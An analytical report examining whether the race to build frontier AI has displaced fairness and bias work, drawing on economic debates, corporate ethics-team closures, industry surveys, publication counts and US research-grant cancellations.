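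Bargaining power matters because workers don't automatically receive the value they add. The lecture cites research by Acemoglu and two co-authors, which found that five years after companies appointed a manager with a business school education, average wages were 6.7% lower in the United States and hourly wages were 2.8% lower in Denmark. These managers didn't make their companies more productive, and seem simply to have shared less of the profit with workers.

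Bargaining power also affects which machines a company buys. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that a company may automate to make its workers easier to replace, even if this lowers productivity. Suppose a product earns a surplus of $100 million, and workers with rare know-how can bargain for $40 million of it. A machine that makes their know-how unnecessary would reduce the surplus to $90 million but cut the workers' share to $15 million. The owners would get $75 million instead of $60 million, so they buy the machine, although it wastes $10 million. The workers can then bargain for even less next time.

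The underlying technology doesn't require this. Acemoglu and colleagues describe three imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One would guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so that airlines could stop paying for trained mechanics. Another would help trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults. The third would teach them to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone yet knows how to do. They regard only technologies that create new work, like the spacecraft tool, as unambiguously good for workers, because a tool that helps novices also exposes veterans to competition. New work matters a great deal in the long run. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialities that didn't exist in 1940.

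AI developers mostly build what their customers will buy, and many also want to build machines that outperform humans at everything. So Acemoglu and Johnson look to unions, voters and laws to change the direction of AI development. They point to the United Auto Workers, an American union that fought in the 1960s for machine operators to get new skills and tasks as car factories automated. German and Japanese manufacturers also automated quickly, but they tried to retrain workers and create technical jobs for them, while American companies mostly didn't. That difference is some evidence that companies could choose how automation affected their workers.

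Acemoglu and Johnson mainly discuss pay and working conditions, and their argument doesn't transfer neatly to discrimination by software. Factory workers met every day and could compare wages, but people rejected by a hiring filter don't know each other. Most of them don't know that a filter rejected them, so they can't vote against the harm. An audit can reveal it, so fairness work is partly a source of political pressure. If frontier AI displaced audits, courts and campaigners would also lose the evidence they need to get the harm repaired later.

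### Can anyone steer a technology?

Critics of Acemoglu and Johnson mostly doubt that governments know enough to choose a direction for technology. The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing their book in the TLS (2024), wrote that we can diagnose a technology's effects after it arrives but can hardly predict them beforehand. The Independent Institute adds that special interests may capture the policy. Gebru, whose politics are very different, has the same worry about AI safety rules.

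Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, also criticizes the definition used by Acemoglu and colleagues, who call a technology pro-worker if it makes expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Gans notes that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so spreading an ability tends to make it cheaper. Universal schooling took away the high pay that literate people once enjoyed, yet nobody calls schooling anti-worker. He thinks economists should identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, before proposing remedies.

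Acemoglu and colleagues can answer part of this criticism. They identify distorted incentives, including an American tax code that taxes a company more for hiring people than for buying software to replace them. Equalising those taxes does not require predicting what AI will do. The criticism is convincing against officials who try to pick good tools in advance, but much less so against a right to bargain or to sue, which people can use once the effects are visible.

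A more worrying objection is that workers have bargaining power only while employers need them, since a strike would achieve nothing at a company that could run without its staff. In February 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues still considered AI that exceeds all human abilities a distant prospect, but Amodei expects AI to become so good and cheap in the long run that today's economic arrangements stop making sense. If he is right, workers would lose the leverage that strikes give them and have only their votes. That would make Acemoglu's demand that democratic institutions decide AI's direction more urgent but also harder to enforce.

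### Why waiting can raise the price of repair

Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, suggests that society deal with AI's harms after they appear. He argues that confining AI to safe uses in advance would stop people from discovering what it's good for. He is optimistic that society can correct harms later because we have learned to live with flawed people. Whether his approach is wise depends heavily on how hard the harms are to correct once they appear.

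Suppose the vendor of the biased hiring filter could repair it before launch for $200,000, by collecting better data and retraining it. Five years later 2,000 employers use the filter. Any repair changes the scores, so each employer has to test the new version and reset its own cut-offs, at $20,000 apiece. If the vendor has to cover this, the repair now costs $40.2 million. In general, with *n* customers,

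cost of repair = $200,000 + $20,000 × *n*

Now suppose the vendor expects that leaving the bias in place will lead to a $2.3 million settlement, the amount SafeRent paid. Before launch, repair is cheaper than the settlement. Once the vendor has more than 105 customers, the settlement is cheaper, and a threat of legal action that would have persuaded the vendor to repair the bias at the start no longer does. The repair may still be well worth making for everyone else. If the bias costs rejected applicants $20 million a year in lost pay, the savings would cover the price of the repair in about two years, but the vendor would receive none of that money.

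Data can make the problem worse. After five years, the employers' records of who did well in the job cover only people whom the filter let through, so a vendor that wants to train a fairer filter will find few examples of successful women with career breaks. If job sites have also adopted the old scoring scale, a competitor with a fairer product has to make it work with that scale or persuade them all to change.

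Research itself can get stuck on automation. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies have built their skills and customer relationships around it. Start-ups often build on those companies' platforms and hope to sell to them, so they focus on automation too. Automation is ready to sell, while tools that assist workers may need years of investment.

Software is easier to correct than this suggests when the vendor runs it centrally, because one update can reach every customer overnight, at almost no cost per customer if nobody has to reset anything. Physical equipment, such as a pulse oximeter, is harder to change because it has to be replaced, but it does wear out. Even settled habits can change. Acemoglu and colleagues recount that about 10% of American hospitals used electronic health records when Congress passed a law with incentives and penalties in 2009, and almost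 all did within a decade. But that took federal money and legislation, so a large installed base may leave repair possible while increasing the political pressure it requires.

### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a reason to think society will have time to act before harms become entrenched. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish invention (a new AI method), innovation (a product that uses it) and adoption (someone's decision to use the product), and argue that each has its own limit on how fast it can happen. A laboratory can therefore make a startling advance long before most employers and hospitals change how they work.

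In the filter example, repair becomes more expensive than a settlement once a vendor has 105 customers. A vendor that gains 20 customers a year takes more than five years to reach that number, and in that time a regulator could investigate, hold hearings and pass a rule. A vendor that gains 1,000 a year reaches it in under six weeks.

Adoption may be faster for AI than for electricity because nobody has to wire a building. An employer that already takes applications through a vendor's website might receive an AI filter as a routine update. People are probably more careful with AI where mistakes are dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks separately. But employers have little reason to go slowly with AI in hiring, because a wrongful rejection matters very little to them when they have plenty of other applicants, even though it matters enormously to the person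 rejected.

Slow adoption does not ensure that anyone will use the extra time to address harms. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, citing Acemoglu and Johnson, expect AI, as a normal technology, to have downsides such as inequality, as earlier technologies did in capitalist societies. Slow adoption would also delay the cures and growth that Amodei hopes for.

### What history should look like if each view is right

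The four positions lead to different expectations about when repair comes and what brings it about:

| Position | Timing of repair | Cause of repair | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Follows rising incomes and falling prices, even without new laws | Cheaper goods and more jobs | Long growth that leaves the injured group no better off |
| Political pressure | Follows new votes, unions or legal rights | Strikes, elections and lawsuits | Widespread repair before the group gains any power |
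| Persistence | Comes later the more equipment, data and standards have built up | Replacement of old equipment, or pressure strong enough to cover the cost | Quick, cheap repair of something already in wide use |
| Slow adoption | Comes while few people use the technology | Institutions that act on early evidence | Long delay even though the technology spread slowly |

Countries that industrialised tended to become both richer and more democratic, so we can't tell from the eventual improvement in conditions alone whether growth or political pressure caused it. Growth may even have helped create the pressure. Amodei expects better health and education to strengthen democracy, and Acemoglu and Johnson note that factories brought together the workers who later organised. British workers waited decades for a share of industrial growth, and the order of events in those decades is better evidence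 of the cause than the wages they eventually earned.

Cases where only one of the two causes was present are even better evidence. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, greatly raised the productivity of farming in the American South. The enslaved people who picked the cotton had no power, and Acemoglu and Johnson describe how the machine's spread made slavery more savage. Growth clearly did not repair the harm here, but the case is extreme because slaveholders used violence to prevent the bargaining and job-changing through which growth might otherwise have raised pay. The political view would be harder to defend in a case where people were free to change jobs but had no union or vote, and their pay rose anyway.

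## Have AI companies cut their fairness work?

Fairness work and frontier AI compete most directly inside technology companies, where the same executives set the budgets and deadlines for both. Since 2020, Google, Twitter, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have closed, broken up or reorganised teams that studied the harms their AI could do. But much of those teams' work had nothing to do with discrimination, and many of their members moved to other jobs at the same company. A list of closed teams therefore overstates how much fairness work the companies lost.

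Suppose a company moves all ten members of its fairness team into the groups that build its products. If they keep auditing full time, the company does as much fairness work as before and may do it better, because an auditor who sits with the engineers can catch a biased hiring filter early. But if their new managers have them spend four days a week on product features, the company loses 80% of its fairness work without laying anyone off. An auditor who wants to delay a launch also has to persuade a manager who is responsible for launching on time.

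### Closures and reorganisations, 2020–2023

Google dismissed the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell soon afterwards. Reports disagree about why Gebru was dismissed. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* mentions a paper in which she criticised large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Bove's *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (2023) mentions her criticism of Google's stance on diversity, an account that Google disputed.

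In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, described this as an attempt to stabilise the teams, and *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* called the result a new centre of expertise. Google reorganised the teams rather than closing them. It did so almost two years before ChatGPT, so the race that ChatGPT set off can't have caused the change.

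In November 2022, less than a week after becoming Twitter's chief executive, Elon Musk eliminated its ethical AI team. Days later, he began laying off thousands of other employees. According to Bove, the team had been studying political bias, knew what Musk intended, and rushed to publish months of research before he arrived. Amazon laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service, in March 2023.

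Meta instead dispersed its staff to other teams. In September 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, and it told Fortune that most of them had moved to product teams. In November 2023 it broke up a separate Responsible AI team. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* reports that its members went to the generative AI product group and to AI infrastructure projects. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its core products, and that they would continue to support responsible AI. Infrastructure projects are an unlikely place for auditing work, however, and an earlier restructuring had already left what Business Insider called a “shell of a team”.

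The best-documented case is Microsoft's ethics and society team. Platformer reported that it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and most of the others moved elsewhere in Microsoft. On 6 March 2023 the company eliminated the rest of the team, as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after the October reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that the pressure from Microsoft's top two executives to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was “very very high”. He said much of the team would therefore move to other parts of the company. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, saying “the pressures remain the same”. This is very direct evidence of displacement, because the manager who moved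 the staff gave the pressure to release models as his reason.

Microsoft said its overall investment in responsibility work was growing. It told Fortune that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics, some in product teams and some in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. A former member of the closed team said that product staff often couldn't see how those rules applied to them, and that the team's job had been to show them. Microsoft's account may well be true, but a company can employ more people on responsible AI and still lose those who help product staff apply the rules.

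Microsoft very likely cut the team because of the delays it could cause rather than to save money. If each of the 30 members cost $300,000 a year, the team cost $9 million a year. Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, more than 200 times as much.

Even before the closure, the team could only advise. In a memo, it warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could imitate an artist's work from little more than the artist's name, and suggested blocking living artists' names. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking them. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. The dispute was about artists' livelihoods, not discrimination, but a warning about bias would have gone to the same managers.

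### Google's later moves

Google has repeatedly reorganised its responsibility staff. Its Responsible Innovation team checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. In January 2024 the team's founder, Jen Gennai, left, and Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, which polices abuse. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

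Three months later Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its frontier AI laboratory. Google's *Building for our AI future* said the move was meant to bring the teams “closer to where the models are built and scaled”. It also announced more investment in testing.

In August 2026 Google was moving people out of DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. If being near the models was a good reason for the 2024 move, it also counts against this one. But the team members kept their jobs, and their work included cybersecurity threats, so we can infer little from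 the move about the amount of fairness work. Google (2026) says that experts review each AI launch against a wide array of risks, but this doesn't show how much of their time goes to bias.

For other companies in 2025, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Causey (2025), in *Responsible AI is dying. Long live responsible AI*, had the impression that few teams with "AI" in their name had been cut as deeply as responsible AI teams. He had seen two such layoffs announced on LinkedIn that morning. But he gave no counts, and people notice layoffs in their own field more than layoffs elsewhere. He put some of the blame on the field itself, including weak technical skills and a failure to offer what product teams needed. He also pointed out that people see the field's failures but not its successes. If an auditor fixes a hiring filter before launch, nobody sees the rejections this prevented, which makes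 the auditor's job hard to defend when a manager is looking for cuts.

### More policies, less work on bias

The survey by the AI Index and McKinsey covers far more organisations than these few technology companies. It asked business leaders in many industries, though none in China, which AI risks they considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. These are some of the results that Stanford HAI published:

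| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Actively mitigated, 2024 | Actively mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |

The share of organisations working to reduce unfairness fell by seven points, the largest drop for any of the 13 risks that appeared in both years. Roughly half of the drop came from fewer leaders considering the risk relevant, and the rest came from a smaller share of those who did acting on it. In 2024, for every 34 organisations that considered the risk relevant, 29 were mitigating it, or about 85%. Had that ratio held in 2025, mitigation would have fallen only to about 26%.

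Over the same year, the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Policies can spread while mitigation declines, because a company can have a policy without doing mitigation work. Among 100 companies that match these percentages, for example, 13 might write their first AI policy, which tells staff to check a chatbot's facts and not to paste customer files into it. Seven others, which have had policies for years, might stop auditing their software for bias.

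A 2025 survey of 1,221 respondents by the consultancy BCG suggests that this kind of shallow growth is common. The share of organisations setting up responsible AI programmes rose from 52% in 2022 to 85%, but the share with fully mature ones rose only from 16% to 25%. Many had written policies and trained staff, but their testing was underdeveloped or absent. BCG sells help with such programmes, so it has an incentive to report shortcomings, but its results fit the McKinsey figures well.

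The McKinsey figures count organisations, not hours of work. If a third more organisations were using AI in 2025 than in 2024, 22% of the larger number would be about as many as 29% of the smaller one, and the total amount of fairness work might not have fallen. Each job applicant would still be less protected than before. The 2025 survey also offered two new answers, which may have drawn some leaders away from the older ones.

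### Which test results developers publish

AI developers publish far more about what their models can do than about whether the models are biased. Stanford HAI compared seven well-known models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all their developers published scores on the standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Stanford HAI also looked for results on nine tests of responsible AI, including BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people. Most of the 63 possible results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two.

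Developers may have tested a model for bias even if they published no score. They run their own checks but, as Stanford HAI acknowledges, rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. They are also disclosing less about other subjects. The average score on an index of how much AI companies reveal about their models fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on training data and computing power. The missing bias results may therefore reflect a general reluctance to publish rather than neglect of fairness. Still, a developer that publishes its programming scores but not its bias scores gives its rivals no reason to compete on bias.

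Some developers may have published more for the newer models they have released since. But Stanford HAI has reported the same gap three years in a row, so a sudden improvement would be surprising.

### What practitioners say gets in the way

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025, and most were interview studies. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft, but its findings aren't especially favorable to the industry.

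In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a scandal or acting on their own initiative, and some found biases "by happenstance". Studies published after 2023 more often describe established procedures. Some specialists had built their own systems for testing fairness, and some developers had come to see such tests as routine. So the practice became more professional while Microsoft and Meta were dissolving central teams. This partly supports the companies' claim that the work moved rather than stopped.

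But researchers can interview only people who still do this work, or at least still want to talk about it. The studies also end in August 2025 and describe conditions some time before publication, so they could easily have missed a decline that began that year. Companies with specialists may have got better at fairness testing while others gave it up.

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies put other AI development ahead of responsible AI. Practitioners describe severely understaffed teams and managers who assign engineers to the core model first. Responsible AI teams have to fit their tests into the product team's schedule, which often leaves time only for a superficial check. Leaders tend to push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some colleagues avoid the field because other jobs come with more resources, and some who work in it burn out. These problems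 are worse at start-ups than at large companies.

These complaints are partly effects of the race to build frontier AI, but Deng and colleagues found them in studies from 2019, 2020 and 2021 as well as in recent ones. Fairness work was short of staff and time before the frontier boom, so a company that left the race wouldn't necessarily fund it properly.

More money wouldn't remove every obstacle either. Many practitioners who use fairness software don't understand the differences between the measures it offers. In one study, people tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting sex from the data. That wouldn't have fixed the imaginary hiring filter, which never used sex. Generative AI has made the skills gap worse. Because a chatbot can write anything about anyone, defining a fair answer is much harder than counting how many women a filter rejects.

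Practitioners often win over reluctant managers by citing the law. Deng and colleagues call existing and expected regulation a powerful way to get companies to invest. But 87% of BCG's respondents said that people or bodies inside the organisation mainly held it to account for its use of AI, and only 7.5% named outside regulators. The two findings are compatible if boards ask questions partly because they fear regulators. In that case, weaker rules would reduce fairness work even at companies that have never dealt with a regulator.

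### How far frontier AI explains the cuts

Relative displacement is almost certain because spending on frontier AI has grown so fast. Absolute displacement certainly happened to some teams, and the McKinsey survey suggests it happened at many organisations in 2025. Nobody has shown that the total amount of fairness work in industry fell.

The main rival explanation to counterfactual displacement is ordinary cost-cutting. Bove reported that technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people in 2022 and early 2023 and treated ethics teams as dispensable. Twitter's case supports this explanation, because it eliminated its team weeks before ChatGPT appeared, when it wasn't a serious competitor in frontier AI and its new owner was cutting nearly everything. Twitch, a streaming service, also closed its team, so companies evidently do this even when they have no frontier model to build.

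Cost-cutting explains Microsoft's cuts less well. The October reorganisation preceded the company's large layoffs by about three months and probably removed more of the team than the layoffs did, since only about seven people remained after it. Montgomery also blamed the rush to release OpenAI's models, not the budget. Without that rush, Microsoft would probably have kept more of its central team for longer. Meta's 2023 decision looks similar, because Meta moved the staff to generative AI while trying to catch up with its rivals, but no executive is on record giving that as the reason.

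The boom has also created responsible AI work. Nearly a third of the programmes in BCG's survey were less than a year old, and another 40% were between one and three years old, so most began after generative AI became popular. Many of those organisations might otherwise have had no programme. They worry mostly about inaccuracy and security, which are problems for any business that uses a chatbot. At such organisations, frontier AI may be displacing fairness work indirectly, by giving the people responsible for AI risks more urgent work.

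Politics may account for some of the drop in 2025. That year President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and American companies faced congressional subpoenas over "woke AI", so a company might have dropped its fairness work or just stopped mentioning it in surveys. Politics can't easily explain why work on explainability declined too. But fairness declined more, as we'd expect if political pressure added to a general shift towards accuracy and security. If so, the drop should be steepest in the United States. The closest regional figures are organisations' average scores for the maturity of their responsible AI practices, on a scale from 1 to 4. These rose by 0.1 in North America and by 0.3 or more everywhere else, but they cover privacy and security as well as fairness.

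## Has fairness research lost papers, researchers and funding?

Academics' fairness work is easier to count than companies' because academics publish theirs. AI academics publish mainly at conferences. Stanford HAI used keywords to find responsible AI papers among those accepted by six leading conferences. Four of the conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) cover AI in general, while AIES and FAccT specialise in its ethics and social effects.

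| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias papers | 150 | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Security and safety papers | 215 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| All responsible AI papers | 644 | 696 | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 |
| Fairness as a share of responsible AI | 23% | 24% | 21% | 32% | 30% |
| Fairness papers per 100 safety papers | 70 | 59 | 77 | 78 | 72 |

Fairness papers tripled between 2021 and 2025, so this part of the field did not shrink. Safety research doesn't seem to have taken fairness's place either, since safety papers grew by almost the same proportion. But the gap between the two widened from 65 papers to 179, which may help explain why some fairness researchers feel crowded out.

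The counts are also evidence against relative displacement. Responsible AI made up about 8% of the papers at each general conference in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that this share has been flat since 2019, although AAAI's fell between 2024, when it was around 13%, and 2025. If responsible AI was 8% of all papers in both 2021 and 2025, fairness rose from about 1.9% of the total (23% of 8%) to 2.4% (30% of 8%). The estimate is rough because the fairness counts include the two specialist conferences, but it gives no sign of a shrinking share.

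Whether fairness research would have grown more without the AI boom is harder to judge. The number of fairness papers grew by about 19% a year between 2021 and 2023. At that rate, there would have been 300 in 2025, which is 162 fewer than there were. So the boom may have added fairness papers. But two years is a short period to project from, and some of the extra papers probably study the new chatbots. Fairness research on whether a chatbot stereotypes nurses doesn't help people harmed by older systems, such as a woman rejected by a hiring filter.

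Within the worldwide total, the United States' contribution fell from 788 responsible AI papers in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812. Europe's fell in both years. Such a large swing in one year may partly reflect how Stanford HAI assigned papers to countries, and the figures cover all of responsible AI, so American fairness research may have fallen by more or less than half. If it did fall, Chinese papers may not have made up for it, since Chinese researchers have so far done little work on general methods for measuring and reducing bias.

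### Bias research at the leading companies

Frontier AI companies seem to have contributed little to the growth. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment (making a model behave as people intend), while their interest in bias had faded. According to the paper, only academics now give attention to bias.

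To reach this result, Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "fairness", "safety" and "risk", and dropped the papers without them, about half of the total. They then used a language model from OpenAI to pick out the papers about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. Finally, they used a language model to sort these papers by title and abstract into eight categories, including "ethics and bias" and "testing and evaluation". For most of their comparisons, they divided the credit for a paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

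Allowing only one category per paper could make bias research seem to disappear when it has only changed form. Suppose a company's researchers used to write papers about sexism in language models, and now include a test for sexism in a long paper that also covers accuracy and security. The earlier papers would count as "ethics and bias", but the new one would probably count as "testing and evaluation". Strauss and colleagues themselves observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality and deal with it before release.

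Their sample has other gaps. They searched for papers that mention terms such as "language model" or "transformer", so they would probably miss a study of bias in an ordinary credit-scoring system. They also found signs that several institutions published less generative AI research overall in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be keeping results from its competitors. A company that stops publishing research on bias may still be doing that research, but nobody outside the company can benefit from it.

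Strauss and colleagues blame the decline on commercial pressure and concern about existential risk, and the peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), gives the same explanation. It is plausible, but it is their interpretation, because a set of papers shows what companies published, not why they published it. They support it with the history of alignment research, which grew partly out of writing about existential risk, and with examples such as OpenAI letting its image generator depict brands and real people.

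If ideas about existential risk caused the decline in bias research, it should be steepest at Anthropic and OpenAI, where those ideas have been most influential. If commercial pressure caused it, bias research should have declined at all five companies as they rushed to release products. John Montgomery's recorded remarks support the commercial explanation at Microsoft, but they concern a product team rather than published research.

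University research has gaps too. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers that mention hiring, recruiting, advertising or marketing. After dividing credit among institutions, they counted 16 from the universities and five from the companies, or about 0.4% of all generative AI papers. Fairness research can therefore grow quickly while hardly anyone studies how generative AI affects job applicants.

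### Before the boom

Most companies that publish AI research had published nothing on responsible AI before ChatGPT appeared. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) identified 519 companies that held an AI patent and had published at least one AI paper. Only 34.5% of them, about 179, published anything on responsible AI between 2010 and 2022. Companies did proportionately less of this research than universities under each of three ways of classifying the papers.

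Companies were also expanding their other research faster than their research on responsible AI. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with an industry author rose from 29% to 37% at the leading general AI conferences, but stayed between about 20% and 23% at the conferences on responsible AI. These data end in the year ChatGPT was released, so they can't show the effects of the boom that followed. As a baseline, they suggest that companies would have given responsible AI a modest place in their research even without the boom.

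IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, publishing responsible AI research at rates comparable to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the leading responsible AI conferences had an author from industry, including ten with authors from Google and nine with authors from Microsoft. So if two or three companies withdrew, the field could lose some of its most influential research with little change in the number of papers.

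Industry researchers also concentrated on bias, algorithmic fairness and explaining models' decisions, while academics wrote more about ethics, human rights and the wider effects of AI. For example, a company engineer might work out how to equalise a hiring filter's error rates, but would be less likely to ask whether employers should use the filter.

### Who studies bias now

Another count suggests that research on AI bias has almost stopped growing. For *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on the subject from academic databases and checked their relevance by hand. The number per year rose from 53 in 2021 to 145 in 2023, but then only to 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Stanford HAI's count more than doubled over the same two years.

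Neither count shows a fall in bias research. The counts may differ because a keyword search also finds papers that discuss bias without being mainly about it. If the hand-checked count is more accurate, dedicated bias research has levelled off while AI research overall kept growing, which would be relative displacement. But the 692 papers are a selection, and Shrestha and colleagues found some of them by following citations, which tends to miss recent papers.

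Papers on language models and on general methods account for most of the increase after 2022. The number of papers on bias in health care stayed fairly steady, so the boom doesn't seem to have drawn researchers away from that subject, or brought many to it.

The field depends heavily on a few places. American researchers were the first authors of 48.7% of the papers, and first authors usually do most of the work. In research on general fairness methods, Google had 18.6% of the contributions from leading institutions when Shrestha and colleagues counted every author, but 9.6% when they counted only first authors. Carnegie Mellon University had the largest share of first authors, at 15.8%. Google's researchers have therefore helped with many papers that academics led. Those academics could probably continue without Google more easily than without their own salaries and grants.

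Safety research could still have grown by recruiting people who used to study fairness. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped coauthorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The papers were split almost evenly between safety and ethics, and 9.5% used terms from both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

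Co-author links between safety and ethics rely on a small number of well-connected people, but this seems to be mostly a feature of the network as a whole, rather than of the divide between the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, and the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Other evidence of a divide is real but modest. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

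This separation makes a mass move from fairness to safety less likely, since people who moved would have brought their old collaborators closer to their new ones. But it doesn't rule one out, because 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller pooled each author's papers, so someone who studied bias in 2021 and switched to safety in 2024 looks the same as someone who always studied both. Sorting each author's papers by date would be a simple test of whether safety drew researchers away from fairness.

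### Industry jobs, computing power and data

Industry attracts AI researchers with high pay, large computing budgets and data that universities don't have. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier research that found nearly 70% of new AI PhDs chose industry over academia. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites another study in which a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry. Neither figure is specific to fairness researchers.

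Even a count of fairness researchers who moved to industry could overstate how many the field lost because of the boom. Suppose a university trains ten people who can audit a hiring filter, and seven take jobs in industry. If five would have gone without the boom, the boom drew away only two. If one of those two keeps auditing software at a company, fairness work has lost one person to the boom. The university, however, has lost two people who could have criticised the company freely and trained others to do the same.

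Researchers who stay in universities may also depend on the industry. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. This makes Gebru's call for independent funding easier to understand, though it doesn't mean that the companies dictated the results.

More computing power would solve only part of the universities' problem. A researcher can test whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice by sending it thousands of invented questions, although this costs money. To learn what advice real women receive, and whether they follow it, the researcher needs records of actual conversations. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold those records and rarely share them. They propose giving approved academics limited access, with privacy protections for users and legal protection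 for participating companies.

Despite industry's influence, public and non-profit funders support far more of the research than companies do. Gnewuch and Ruas read the acknowledgements in papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% of the papers acknowledged industry funding, and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The industry share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. These figures cover AI research in general and are minimums, because authors don't always name their funders. They still suggest that losing public grants would hurt fairness research more than losing a company's support.

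### American grants since 2025

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and misinformation. Researchers could not appeal the cancellations. Its *Statement of NSF priorities* (2025) says that projects whose impact is limited to groups defined by protected characteristics, such as race or sex, “do not effectuate NSF priorities”.

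Some of the cancelled projects concerned AI. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research* reported that one computer scientist had been studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported that Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI more than a year before it was due to end. She had thought the grant was “totally safe” and received no official explanation.

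An audit of a hiring filter could lose funding even though the NSF's new priorities appear to allow it. Such an audit compares men with women rather than serving only one group, and the NSF says it may still fund research on a protected characteristic when that is essential to the question. It also says there is no list of words for applicants to avoid. However, the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, the NSF and other agencies relied heavily on keyword searches to choose which University of California grants to cancel. A keyword search can't distinguish an audit from a diversity programme, so a cautious researcher may leave out the words or choose another subject.

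The NSF had cancelled more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion by September 2025, according to *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation* (Lakhani, 2025), which reported a judge's refusal to block the cuts. The total covers every field of science, and there is no separate figure for research on AI and discrimination. If one grant in fifty concerned it, the loss would be about 32 projects and $20 million, enough to hurt a field in which a few hundred papers a year is a large output.

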